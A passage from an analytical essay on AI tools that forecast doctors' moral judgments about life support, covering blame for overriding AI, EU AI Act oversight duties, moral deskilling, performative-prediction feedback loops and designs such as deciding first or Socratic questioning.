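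Participants were more forgiving when they knew that the AI made mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they learned how often the AI wrongly called a scan normal. Bernstein thinks such information also increases sympathy for radiologists who contradict an AI. A doctor who departs from a BAIT forecast could not defend herself this way, because nobody knows how often the majority of her colleagues is morally wrong.

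### Punishing a selfish choice

The cancer and radiology experiments concern medical skill. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied a moral choice using real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice to be selfish or to be generous, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4.

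The researchers then described these choices to 633 Americans, who could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishing each one. Each point spent took three points from the person being punished. For a selfish choice, participants spent an average of 5.41 points when the person had received no advice, 4.34 when the advice was to be selfish, and 6.12 when it was to be generous. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no detectable difference to the punishment, although participants held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI ones when people followed their advice.

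Even generous people received a little more punishment if they had ignored selfish advice (about 2.2 points, compared with 1.9 without advice). This small difference suggests that some people dislike defiance even when they should approve of the result.

The experiments conflict on whether agreement protects people as much as disagreement harms them. In Leib and colleagues' study, following selfish advice reduced punishment by more than rejecting generous advice increased it. In the brain-bleed case, sharing the AI's mistake helped the radiologist only slightly, while contradicting the AI hurt much more. One explanation is that the radiologist's error looked easy to avoid because the AI had been right about a plain fact, whereas someone who recommends selfishness shares the blame for it. The cancer experiments can't settle this because every doctor in them used AI.

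It is also unclear whether AI has any special role in this. The medical experiments did not test advice from a human colleague, and Leib and colleagues' results suggest that such advice might have had the same effect. This may not matter much for BAIT, since its forecast represents human colleagues.

None of these experiments used a forecast of what colleagues would judge right. Such a forecast might be more damaging to a doctor who ignored it. When Tobia and colleagues asked whether *most* physicians would have made the same decision, the ratings followed a similar pattern, so jurors may have treated the AI's advice partly as a clue to normal practice. BAIT would give jurors a number for normal practice. But hindsight should hurt the doctor less, because no later scan can show that continuing life support was the wrong choice. I expect a family's anger to depend more on how the patient died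 than on the forecast percentage, but no experiment confirms this.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and can disregard or override that output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

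These duties do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The second group can include medical devices, as the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

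The Amsterdam and Groningen tools would probably belong to that group if a company supplied them to hospitals for use with real patients. The fact that they predict doctors' opinions rather than diseases seems a weak reason to exempt them, since doctors would use the predictions to decide on treatment. It is less clear whether a formula with 26 estimated numbers counts as AI under the Act or as ordinary statistics. A general-purpose chatbot does not become a medical device merely because a doctor asks it for moral advice, so the duties for devices would usually not cover it.

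Even where Article 14 applies, it is better suited to a forecast that is normative in effect than to one that is normative by expectation. A warning about automation bias might help a doctor whose judgment is drifting towards the output, but it does nothing for a doctor who already disagrees with the output and is afraid to override it. The Act ensures that she can override the forecast, but not that her hospital or a court will excuse her for doing so. It may make her more exposed to blame, because it also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which could show that she saw the forecast and ignored it.

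### When a written departure protects the doctor

A record can also help a doctor who disagrees with the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up to the brain-bleed experiment in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding that the AI had found. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had also examined the scan beforehand without the AI. The mistake and the harm were the same in both cases, but in the second the radiologist had visibly formed an independent judgment. A doctor might gain similar protection if, before opening the forecast, she wrote down why she wanted to continue life support.

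The forecast could also support her. If a lawyer claimed that no competent doctor would have continued, she could point to the 9% who would. But the formula behind BAIT gives every option some share, even one that no doctor in the expert pool would choose for such a patient, so she would do better to show how many of the 36 actually chose to continue for the invented patients most like hers.

Patients may also benefit. A doctor who gives up early on frail patients may never have to explain it, because each decision looks defensible on its own. If her department reviewed a year of departures from the forecast, it might notice that she often withdrew treatment when most colleagues would have tried another week. It might also find that several doctors had departed from the forecast for the same reason, such as an illness with an unusually high recovery rate, and that the model needed correcting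 rather than the doctors.

Thoral and colleagues want doctors to keep taking minority views into account, but a department that demands written reasons only from doctors who depart from the majority makes the majority option less work and less risky. The department could ask every doctor for reasons instead, though some good reasons are hard to put into writing. When the forecast is nearly even, as it was for the hypothetical 85-year-old patient, a doctor who withdraws treatment has almost as much disagreement to answer as one who continues it.

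## What reliance would change in moral deliberation

A doctor may rely on a forecast because she believes it or because she dreads having to explain why she went against it. In either case, she may often reach the same decision she would have reached without it, but she may deliberate differently. Moral deliberation involves noticing what matters in a case, weighing it, exchanging reasons and answering for the decision. A forecast could help with some of these and make others worse.

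### What a tool strengthens and weakens

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *What Things Do* (2005) that tools shape how people perceive the world and act in it, which he calls technological mediation. A tool always makes some aspects of a situation easier to perceive and others harder. It also encourages some actions and discourages others, as a speed bump discourages driving fast. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which shows parents a fetus they could not otherwise see and presents them with decisions that earlier parents never had to make.

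Vierhout applies this account to BAIT. In her view, a doctor reads her patient through the forecast, much as she reads a fever through a thermometer. The forecast strengthens distanced judgment, which is what people think should be done when they consider a case from afar, and weakens judgment in the moment. In Vierhout's example, someone with a settled view of the death penalty may feel pity or revulsion when he is holding the needle for a lethal injection, and these feelings may change what he does. The doctors in a choice experiment only answer questions about invented patients, so their choices can't reflect much of their judgment in the moment.

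Vierhout calls distanced judgments "objective", but she doesn't mean they are more likely to be true. Judgments made in the moment aren't always better either, for example when a surgeon has grown fond of one of the patients waiting for a kidney. So whether a doctor loses anything when the forecast weakens her reaction to a patient depends on what caused the reaction.

This is a philosophical argument, and Vierhout collected no data from users. The closest available data come from a small survey by Yildiz, who asked people at two hospitals and the consulting firm Deloitte about their moral autonomy when using BAIT. Most answers were positive, although respondents rated the importance of that autonomy even higher than how much of it they had. Yildiz worked with BAIT's maker and had too few respondents to validate the questionnaire. The survey also measured only how autonomous people felt,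 and people can be influenced without noticing, as many participants were in the experiments on moral advice.

### Noticing what matters

A father might agree to surgery for his premature baby but never look at the incubator. The Groningen form records his "yes" as a parental preference, but not the way he said it. A nurse on the Amsterdam ward may feel uneasy about a patient without being able to say why. The doctor has nothing to enter until she can explain her unease, for example by saying "he stiffens whenever we turn him", and can then record the patient's suffering as severe.

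The doctor can still think about the father or the nurse, but she has limited time and may spend it finding out what the form requires. Once she has filled in every field, the case can look complete. Vierhout expects impressions like these to fade because they are hard to put into words or numbers. She compares them to the knowledge of an experienced firefighter who leaves a building because he knows it will collapse, but can't explain how he knows.

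Some of a doctor's impressions should carry less weight. A doctor may think a mother is cold because she doesn't cry, when people in her culture don't cry in front of strangers. If the form leads the doctor to pay less attention to her manner, the baby may get a fairer decision. But the form can't distinguish mistaken impressions from accurate ones, so the doctor may also discount a correct sense that the father is agreeing only out of fear.

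The form can also help users notice relevant facts. A tired doctor might forget to find out whether her patient could accept life with a serious disability, and an empty field would remind her. Poszler and Lange reviewed 45 publications on decision-support systems and ethical decisions, and they list better deliberation as a possible benefit for individual users, partly because such systems can point out morally relevant facts. A paper checklist of the same twelve facts would provide this benefit too, without the forecast.

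### Weighing it

Vierhout bases her account of weighing on the work of the British philosopher Mary Midgley. In Midgley's view, people have many conflicting motives, and they resolve the conflict by thinking about which motives matter most in their lives as a whole. They value things by putting one motive before another. A doctor who weighs a patient's suffering against his chance of recovery is therefore also working out how much each should matter to her.

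With BAIT, the weights are ready before the user begins to deliberate. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) discusses an objection by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers that advisers of this general kind leave users only the decision whether to follow the advice. Liu and colleagues think the objection is partly right, but that users can also reject advice that conflicts with their existing preferences, ignore it, or look for a second opinion.

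Liu and colleagues also object that such software assumes a stable set of values, whereas people give the same consideration more weight in some situations than in others. They regard this flexibility as a necessary part of moral thinking. They are criticizing the adviser proposed by Giubilini and Savulescu, which applies the user's own principles, but the objection also applies to the Amsterdam model. In that model, age counts equally against continuing whatever the state of the patient's lungs. A doctor might reasonably think that age matters less once she knows the state of the lungs.

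Fixed weights do make it easier for people to check their own weighing. In the Amsterdam model, 15 more years of age count about 1.7 times as much against continuing as one more step of frailty (1.85 ÷ 1.08). Few doctors could state their own ratio. A doctor who sees this one and finds it much too high has learned something about her own values or her colleagues'. But she has to look at the weights to learn this, and she may read only the percentage because it is quicker.

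### Exchanging reasons

When the neonatologist, surgeon and anaesthetist meet about a premature baby, they could begin with the forecast. Suppose it is that 91% of experts would advise surgery, and the anaesthetist has doubts. She may decide they aren't worth mentioning, because she would seem to be arguing against most of the specialists in the country rather than speaking as one of three people in a room. As Vierhout points out, the team can't discuss the case with those specialists.

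The weights don't show the experts' reasons, and even Thoral and colleagues, who built the Amsterdam model, had to guess at their own participants' reasons. They expected frailty to have a relatively large effect and were surprised that age mattered more. They suggest that frailty may already have influenced which patients the doctors admitted to intensive care, so that age became more important afterwards. Expected brain damage had a relatively small effect, perhaps because doctors leave it to the patient or family to say which kinds of damage are acceptable. The expected length of stay had no detectable effect, and Thoral and colleagues suggest this is because doctors know how badly they predict it.

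All these guesses are plausible, and which one is right would matter to the anaesthetist. If doctors ignore the length of stay because they can't predict it, they should take it into account for the rare patient whose stay they can predict, but not if they ignore it because they think it morally irrelevant. A colleague at the table could tell her which reason applied.

A forecast might also improve a meeting, especially one between people who trained together and rarely disagree. If it shows that 40% of specialists elsewhere would choose differently, somebody may ask why. A junior doctor who would hesitate to contradict the head of department might find it easier to cite that figure. Whether the forecast encourages discussion or cuts it short probably depends on how divided the experts are and when the team sees the figure. Neither the Amsterdam nor the Groningen researchers have published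 observations of a meeting that used such a forecast.

### Answering for the decision

After a patient dies, his daughter may ask why the doctors stopped treatment. If a doctor replies, "Because 91% of specialists would not have continued," she learns that most specialists would have made the same choice, but not why. If she asks for their reasons, the doctor might not know them.

The specialists can't answer for the decision either, since none of them knows this man existed. If the doctor regards the decision as the specialists', nobody is left who both made it and can explain it. Poszler and Lange call the general problem a moral responsibility gap and list it among the consequences for society found in their review. Such a doctor would also fall short of Yildiz's definition of moral autonomy, which requires the user to bear responsibility and authority for morally supervising both the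 situation and the system.

Vierhout also considers what the family needs. If their baby will not have surgery, she writes, most parents would want to hear it from a doctor who looks them in the eye, and to see that the doctor cares. In support, she claims that defendants accept punishment more willingly if they feel that the judge has seen them as a person. The comparison with parents is her own conjecture, but it is plausible. A doctor who has used BAIT can still have this conversation well, but Vierhout fears that one who has come to think of the patient as a set of inputs will have less to say.

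The pool's support can comfort the doctor without replacing her responsibility. Withdrawing life support is lonely, and knowing that most colleagues would have done it too may help her live with it. The daughter might be relieved that her father's death didn't depend on one doctor's opinion. The doctor can tell the daughter what most colleagues would have done and still give her own reasons, if she has any.

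### Whether the skill would fade

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, one of Liu's co-authors, argued in 2015 that relying on technology for moral decisions could also make people worse at making them over time, which she calls moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues summarise the argument, people become morally skilled by practising often enough in the right conditions. If a machine solves moral problems for them, they practise less and their skills weaken.

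Landes and colleagues argue that gaining another skill, such as cooking, would not make up for losing moral skill, because moral skill is valuable in itself. They contrast it with map reading, which is useful only for getting somewhere. Someone who navigates by phone gets worse at finding the way unaided, but has time to learn other things. Patients also have a practical reason to care about the loss, because they need doctors who can recognise when a forecast is wrong, and a doctor who has stopped practising moral judgment may no longer be able to.

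The argument depends on users letting the forecast replace their own thinking. A doctor who makes up her mind before looking at the forecast still practises moral judgment. Doctors also make moral judgments all day without software, such as how frankly to speak to a frightened patient. Vierhout's worry about a generation of doctors who never develop this skill is more plausible if similar tools spread to many kinds of decision than if BAIT is used for only a few.

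### What colonoscopy can tell us

Nobody seems to have measured whether an AI adviser weakens moral skill, but researchers have begun to measure how AI affects a clinical skill. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

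Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

That is a worrying drop for three months, but AI may not have caused it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study, and it lists changes over time, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. The doctors may also have been busier, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later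 one, counting those done with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matters most for preventing cancer, hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

A newer Norwegian trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

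| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers took the AI away. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher, so the trial can't exclude a small loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but almost none of the improvement remained without it once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. This result is somewhat uncertain because three of these doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy a "reassuring signal" too.

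Together, these studies show that deskilling can happen within months but is far from inevitable. They are better evidence about noticing than about the rest of deliberation. A doctor used to coloured boxes around polyps might search the rest of the screen less carefully, and a doctor used to a form with twelve fields might look less carefully at whatever the form leaves out about a patient's situation. Weighing a patient's suffering against his chances, or explaining a decision to his daughter, is much less like spotting a polyp.

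Practice is also much rarer. The Groningen records contained 91 babies with the bowel disease who had surgery or comfort care over ten years, about nine a year for the whole team. Each chance to practise this decision is therefore more valuable, but a forecast would interrupt very little practice. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, but no test shows that a doctor has judged wrongly about life support, so a decline in moral skill would not show up as a measured drop like the one from 28% to 22%.

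The example of the Norwegian trainees suggests that failing to learn may be a more likely problem than forgetting. A forecast could improve a young doctor's decisions whenever she has it open without teaching her to make them herself. She might still learn something by studying it. Landes and colleagues mention research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after seeing how AI played. But Go players find out who won, and a doctor may have no comparable way to check a moral decision.

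### A forecast that helps to make itself true

Moral views also change across a whole profession, and Vierhout argues that BAIT would slow this down. A model is trained on past judgments, so doctors who treat its output as the standard will keep applying those judgments. She thinks doctors gain many of their new moral insights when someone goes against the accepted view and the result is unexpected, and that they learn more from each such case when the decision is rare. A possible example from the Groningen records is the one baby who survived after surgery that went against both models' recommendations. If the doctors had followed the models, nobody would have known that such a baby could do so well.

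The problem is simplest when nobody updates the model. Schrama (2021), in *Transparent Decision Support in ever-changing healthcare contexts*, noted that BAIT could not yet take in new clinical developments and proposed principles for designing a version that could. Refitting the model regularly on doctors' latest decisions could keep its forecasts current, but this works badly if the forecasts have influenced those decisions, because the model then learns partly from its own output.

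Computer scientists have a general theory of such loops. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may not repay a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes it harder for the customer to repay. They write *D*(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ (for BAIT, the weights). Retraining then repeats one step:

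next θ = the parameters that best fit *D*(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if this step leaves its parameters unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data.

A simplified example shows what this could mean for a moral forecast. Doctors choose between options A and B for the same kind of patient. A share *q* of them privately favours A. A share *w* follows whichever majority the tool reports, and the rest choose as they privately judge. The followers have the same mix of private views as everyone else. If the tool reports a majority for A, then:

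observed support for A = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w*

Suppose 60% of doctors privately favour A and 30% are followers. Observed support is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.30, or 72%. If experience lowers private support to 45% over the following years, observed support falls only to 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.30, or 61.5%. Most doctors now privately prefer B, but a tool refitted on their decisions still shows a majority for A. The table continues the example as private support for A declines further.

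| Privately favour A | Observed support for A | Majority the refitted tool reports |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72.0% | A |
| 45% | 61.5% | A |
| 30% | 51.0% | A |
| 28% | 49.6% | B |

The reported majority survives as long as observed support stays above 50%, which means:

*w* > (0.5 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 45%, the right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.55, so about 9% of doctors are enough to preserve a majority that no longer exists in private.

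When the majority changes, it changes abruptly. Once private support for A falls to 28%, the followers all switch to B, and observed support for A drops from 49.6% to 19.6%. If opinion then moved back towards A, more than 71% of doctors would have to favour it privately before the tool reported a majority for A again. Two professions with identical private views could therefore have opposite forecasts because their doctors' past views differed.

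Checking the forecast against practice would not reveal the problem, because the tool predicts that 61.5% will choose A and 61.5% do. A later survey of the field, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), mentions research on models whose users lose trust after inaccurate predictions. Users of this tool would not have that reason to lose trust, because every prediction comes true.

### How realistic the example is

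The result depends heavily on what followers respond to. Suppose they respond to the percentage instead of the majority, so that a forecast of 60% leads 60% of them to choose A. When private support falls from 60% to 45%, the first refit gives 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 60%, or 49.5%, and the next gives 46.4%. The false majority disappears after one refit, and the forecast approaches the true 45% with further refits.

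This version satisfies the condition that small changes in the model have only small effects, unlike the first version, where a change from 51% to 49% moves all the followers at once. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves more generally that if the data contain a stable signal, suitably adjusted retraining moves towards the direction of that signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. Doctors' private judgments act roughly as that signal when followers respond to the percentage, but when followers respond only to the majority, those judgments can fail to change the forecast for years.

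Real doctors would probably fall between the two versions. Few would follow a forecast of 55% as readily as one of 95%, or treat 60% as a reason to choose A exactly six times out of ten. If the tool used a cut-off to turn the percentage into a recommendation, they would behave more like the doctors in the first version. The example also assumes that using the tool never changes anyone's private view, that the same share of doctors follows it every year, and that the model learns only from decisions made with the tool.

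The published Amsterdam and Groningen models don't meet this last assumption, because neither refits itself on what its users later decide. In the Groningen work, the cut-off is the part most exposed to feedback because, unlike the weights, it comes from real decisions. If the hospital started using the forecasts and later recalculated the cut-off from newer cases, the new cut-off would be based on decisions that the forecasts had influenced.

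Language models are closer to the loop because developers train them on text, some of which people now write with a chatbot's help or under its influence. The survey *Performative Prediction* describes a proof that a model repeatedly trained on its own output eventually stops changing if the share of generated data is small enough. This doesn't guarantee that the model has settled on what people would think without it.

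### Whether people are any less conservative

Defenders of BAIT can reply that doctors were conservative long before it existed, because trainees learn from their seniors and departments have habits. The doctors who hid cancer diagnoses from patients in 1961 agreed with one another without any software. Some resistance to change is also good for patients, who would not want the rules about life support to change with each new conference. Vierhout herself accepts that conservatism does little harm in some areas, such as choosing between surgery and milder treatment for a torn knee meniscus.

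This is a fair reply to anyone who compares BAIT with an ideal profession. But doctors did eventually change their minds about hiding cancer diagnoses. A profession can change like this partly because its members have different habits, so one hospital tries something and others see how it goes. A national forecast gives every hospital the same answer, which could remove some of that variety. Local models would preserve more of it, but they would also preserve local mistakes.

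A second reply is that a visible model can start an argument that would not otherwise happen. Most departments don't know how much weight they give to age. If they saw that age counted more than frailty, some doctors might object, and practice might change sooner. This is why Vierhout thinks BAIT would be a valuable learning tool. Students could use it to study how experts decide, and doctors could compare the weights from different countries, such as India and the Netherlands. Thoral and colleagues recommend testing their model with the general public and patient associations to find out where their views differ from the doctors'.

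This seems to be the strongest reply, but it supports a different use of BAIT from the one that worries Vierhout. A department that spends an afternoon discussing its weights is deliberating about its own values, but a doctor who uses the same software to check the percentage at 3 a.m. is not. A department that buys BAIT for such checks won't necessarily make time to discuss the weights.

Finally, researchers could repeat the choice experiment every few years and ask doctors to answer without seeing a forecast. In the worked example, this would immediately show that only 45% favoured A. Repeating the experiment would take some effort and time. The Amsterdam doctors began listing criteria in May 2022, the last answers came in April 2024, and the study appeared in July 2026, but that is fast enough to track views that change over decades.

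The tool would still have some influence on new answers, because doctors who have used it for years may have adopted its judgments. And repeating the experiment with the same attributes can only show that doctors now weigh those attributes differently. Suppose researchers in 1961 had built a model to predict doctors' judgments about whether to tell patients they had cancer. The form doctors filled in might have listed the patient's age, prognosis and state of mind, and might well have left out whether the patient had a right to know. Doctors could then have filled it in every five years without anyone seeing that they had begun to care about that right.

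## Designs that try to keep users deliberating, and how to test them

A model can't account for considerations that its form leaves out, so users have to keep noticing these themselves. Designers have proposed several ways to help, most of which slow users down or withhold information. This removes some of the convenience that makes a forecast attractive.

### Deciding before seeing the forecast

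The simplest design requires a doctor to record her own decision, and her reason for it, before the software shows what her colleagues would do. This is mainly meant to keep the forecast from acting as a moral standard, since she has to weigh the case before she sees it. The record may also protect her from blame if she departs from the forecast.

Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. They come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with AI. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to choose the highest-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion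 and an explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient.

| Help from the AI | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after deciding, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The forcing functions reduced this error without lowering overall accuracy, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than waiting half a minute.

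Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. A hospital that lets its doctors choose the version they like best may therefore end up with the least protective one.

A question about a meal has a right answer, but a moral dilemma may not. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a moral forecast. Its 2,159 participants read disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, hadn't told their partner about being a millionaire. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. Some then saw what percentage of forum users agreed with them, without any reasons, and everyone answered again.

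After seeing the percentages, participants weakened 15.9% of their judgments, meaning they changed the verdict or became less confident. A control group that saw no percentages weakened 5.3%. Participants who learned they were in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority.

People who record a judgment first can still be influenced by a percentage. Recording it may reduce the effect, but the experiment can't show this because every participant recorded one. The opinions came from strangers on the internet, and a doctor may care more about what her colleagues think. Losing some confidence is not necessarily a mistake, since disagreement can be a good reason for doubt. Having her first answer on record lets the doctor see that she has changed her mind, which many people otherwise fail to notice.

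### Showing the split and the minority's reasons

A display could show the share of doctors who would choose each option and a few sentences from doctors who disagreed with the majority. The doctor who reads that 9% would continue could also read why. This might stop her from treating the majority's choice as the only defensible one, and it would give her something to cite if she had to explain why she chose differently. But BAIT's choice experiments don't collect reasons. Asking for them would lengthen an experiment that fewer than half of the invited doctors in Amsterdam completed, and the reasons would be about invented patients.

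Seeing only the split can also make people too comfortable. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 25.9% of the participants who could still become more confident did so after seeing the split, compared with 8.6% in the control group. A doctor who learns she is among the 91% may stop looking for anything she has missed.

Some participants saw both the split and how certain each side had sounded. Among them, those in the minority weakened about 18% to 20% of the time, instead of 27.3%. Knowing that others on their side are confident may help people hold out, but Chen and colleagues point out that this can protect a mistaken view as well as a sound one.

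Explanations may not prevent deference, though many designers hope they will, because a user who can see the reasons can reject bad ones. In the bridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, participants followed the advice about equally whether or not it came with an argument, so the arguments didn't make them more selective. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of checking what it says.

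People do seem to notice absurd reasons, as Landes, Francis and Everett found with their example of sentient laptops. However, both of these experiments gave reasons for only one side. A doctor who reads the minority's reasons might think harder because she can compare them with the majority's view, but neither experiment tested this.

### Withholding the forecast

When the expert pool is divided or the patient is unusual, the software could also decline to give a figure and suggest that the doctor talk to a colleague. This is meant to keep her from following a forecast she has no good reason to follow. Talking to a colleague would be sensible in the case of the invented 70-year-old, whose forecast was divided between all three options.

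However, showing divided forecasts seems better than withholding them. If the software withholds them all, doctors will see only large majorities, which probably influence them most. Doctors would also lose useful information, since they can learn from a close split that several choices are defensible.

The case for withholding the forecast is stronger when the patient is unusual. The software could compare the patient with those in the choice experiment and withhold the forecast if none of them is similar. But it can only compare facts that are on the form, so it would miss a rare illness with a good chance of recovery. The form could ask the doctor whether it leaves out anything important, and the software could withhold the forecast if she answers yes, but a doctor in a hurry would soon learn to answer no to get it.

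Developers can train chatbots to decline to give moral advice. Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT had learned to recognise the trolley dilemma and no longer took sides on it. But a chatbot may not recognise that a question is a moral one. For example, a man who asks which nursing home is cheapest for his mother may not mention that she wants to stay at home. Krügel and colleagues therefore put more hope in educating users about the limits of chatbots, though they did not test whether this works.

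### Questions instead of verdicts

In 2020 the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would help people reason without telling them what to conclude, so users would have no verdict to defer to. It would supply relevant facts, point out contradictions and vague terms, and ask questions such as "What makes you think that?" If a doctor wrote that her patient had "no quality of life", the assistant might ask what she meant and whether she would say the same about a patient of 40.

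This fits the broader proposal by Landes and colleagues that advisers should inspire people to act morally, not merely tell them how to act. In their view, technology improves someone morally only if it improves her motives. A man who gives to charity because an app tells him to may do a lot of good, but he cares no more about other people than before. They call such an app an authority machine. An inspiration machine gives its user something to think about, so that she sees the reason herself and is moved by it. For example, it might ask a doctor what her patient would find hardest about another month in intensive care, which might lead her to phone his daughter.

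The difference depends on how the user takes the output as well as on its grammar. Landes and colleagues point out that a question like "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as an instruction. They also accept that an inspiration machine is hard to design, because users will treat it as an authority if they respect it too much and ignore it if they respect it too little. Thinking through a moral problem is also tiring, and people mostly expect software to save them effort.

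*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that asking people questions before a discussion can improve it. For the trial, the researchers assigned 1,173 Americans to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

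The researchers scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, and about 62% of them scored above the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The researchers detected a benefit only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

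The chatbot doesn't seem to have pushed people in a particular direction. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who had talked to it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of the control group. But by the end of the discussion, all three groups had changed their views by about the same amount, so the questions may mainly have made people reconsider earlier.

These results are encouraging for a hospital team that has to discuss a premature baby, but they have limits. The language model that asked the questions also scored the discussions, although Li and colleagues checked samples of its scores against human judgments. Nobody's life depended on the outcome, and a better discussion does not always produce a better decision. The researchers also told the chatbot to stay neutral, whereas ordinary chatbots usually answer the question. Team members can spare seven minutes each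 before a planned meeting, but a transplant surgeon at 3 a.m. perhaps cannot.

### Software that argues back

Pim Haselager and colleagues have proposed "reflection machines", which challenge a doctor's planned decision with questions, overlooked data or counterarguments so that she doesn't approve a recommendation automatically. A challenge can also help people who are afraid to disagree with a group. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant whose group had an AI devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But another saw no point in making the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

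However, a challenge to a user's judgment is also an attempt to persuade. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people in Japan to judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them an argument from ChatGPT against each judgment. About 32% reversed their judgment on diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% on pushing a man off a footbridge. Less confident participants were more likely to reverse their judgments, while trust in AI made no detectable difference. In the footbridge dilemma, older participants with lower scores on cognitive tests were especially likely to change their minds.

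No comparison group simply answered twice, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the rates are well above those in Boerstler and colleagues' study of difficult kidney choices, where people departed from their usual answers 12% to 14% of the time.

This could do harm by reversing correct judgments. Suppose a doctor chooses between two options, and her first judgment is right 80% of the time. If a challenge reverses a third of her judgments, whether they are right or wrong, she will then be right only 0.80 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. To avoid making her less accurate, the challenge would have to be at least four times as likely to reverse a wrong judgment as a right one.

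Challenging people less often may help. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested showing an AI's users an explanation of why it might be wrong. Showing the explanation only when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing it every time helped less, and in one setting users with high trust did worse than with no such explanations. These tasks had correct answers, so the researchers could tell when users relied on the AI too much. A hospital can't tell that with a moral forecast, but it could, for example, challenge only doctors who have accepted many forecasts in a row without recording a reason of their own.

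### Using the model away from the live case

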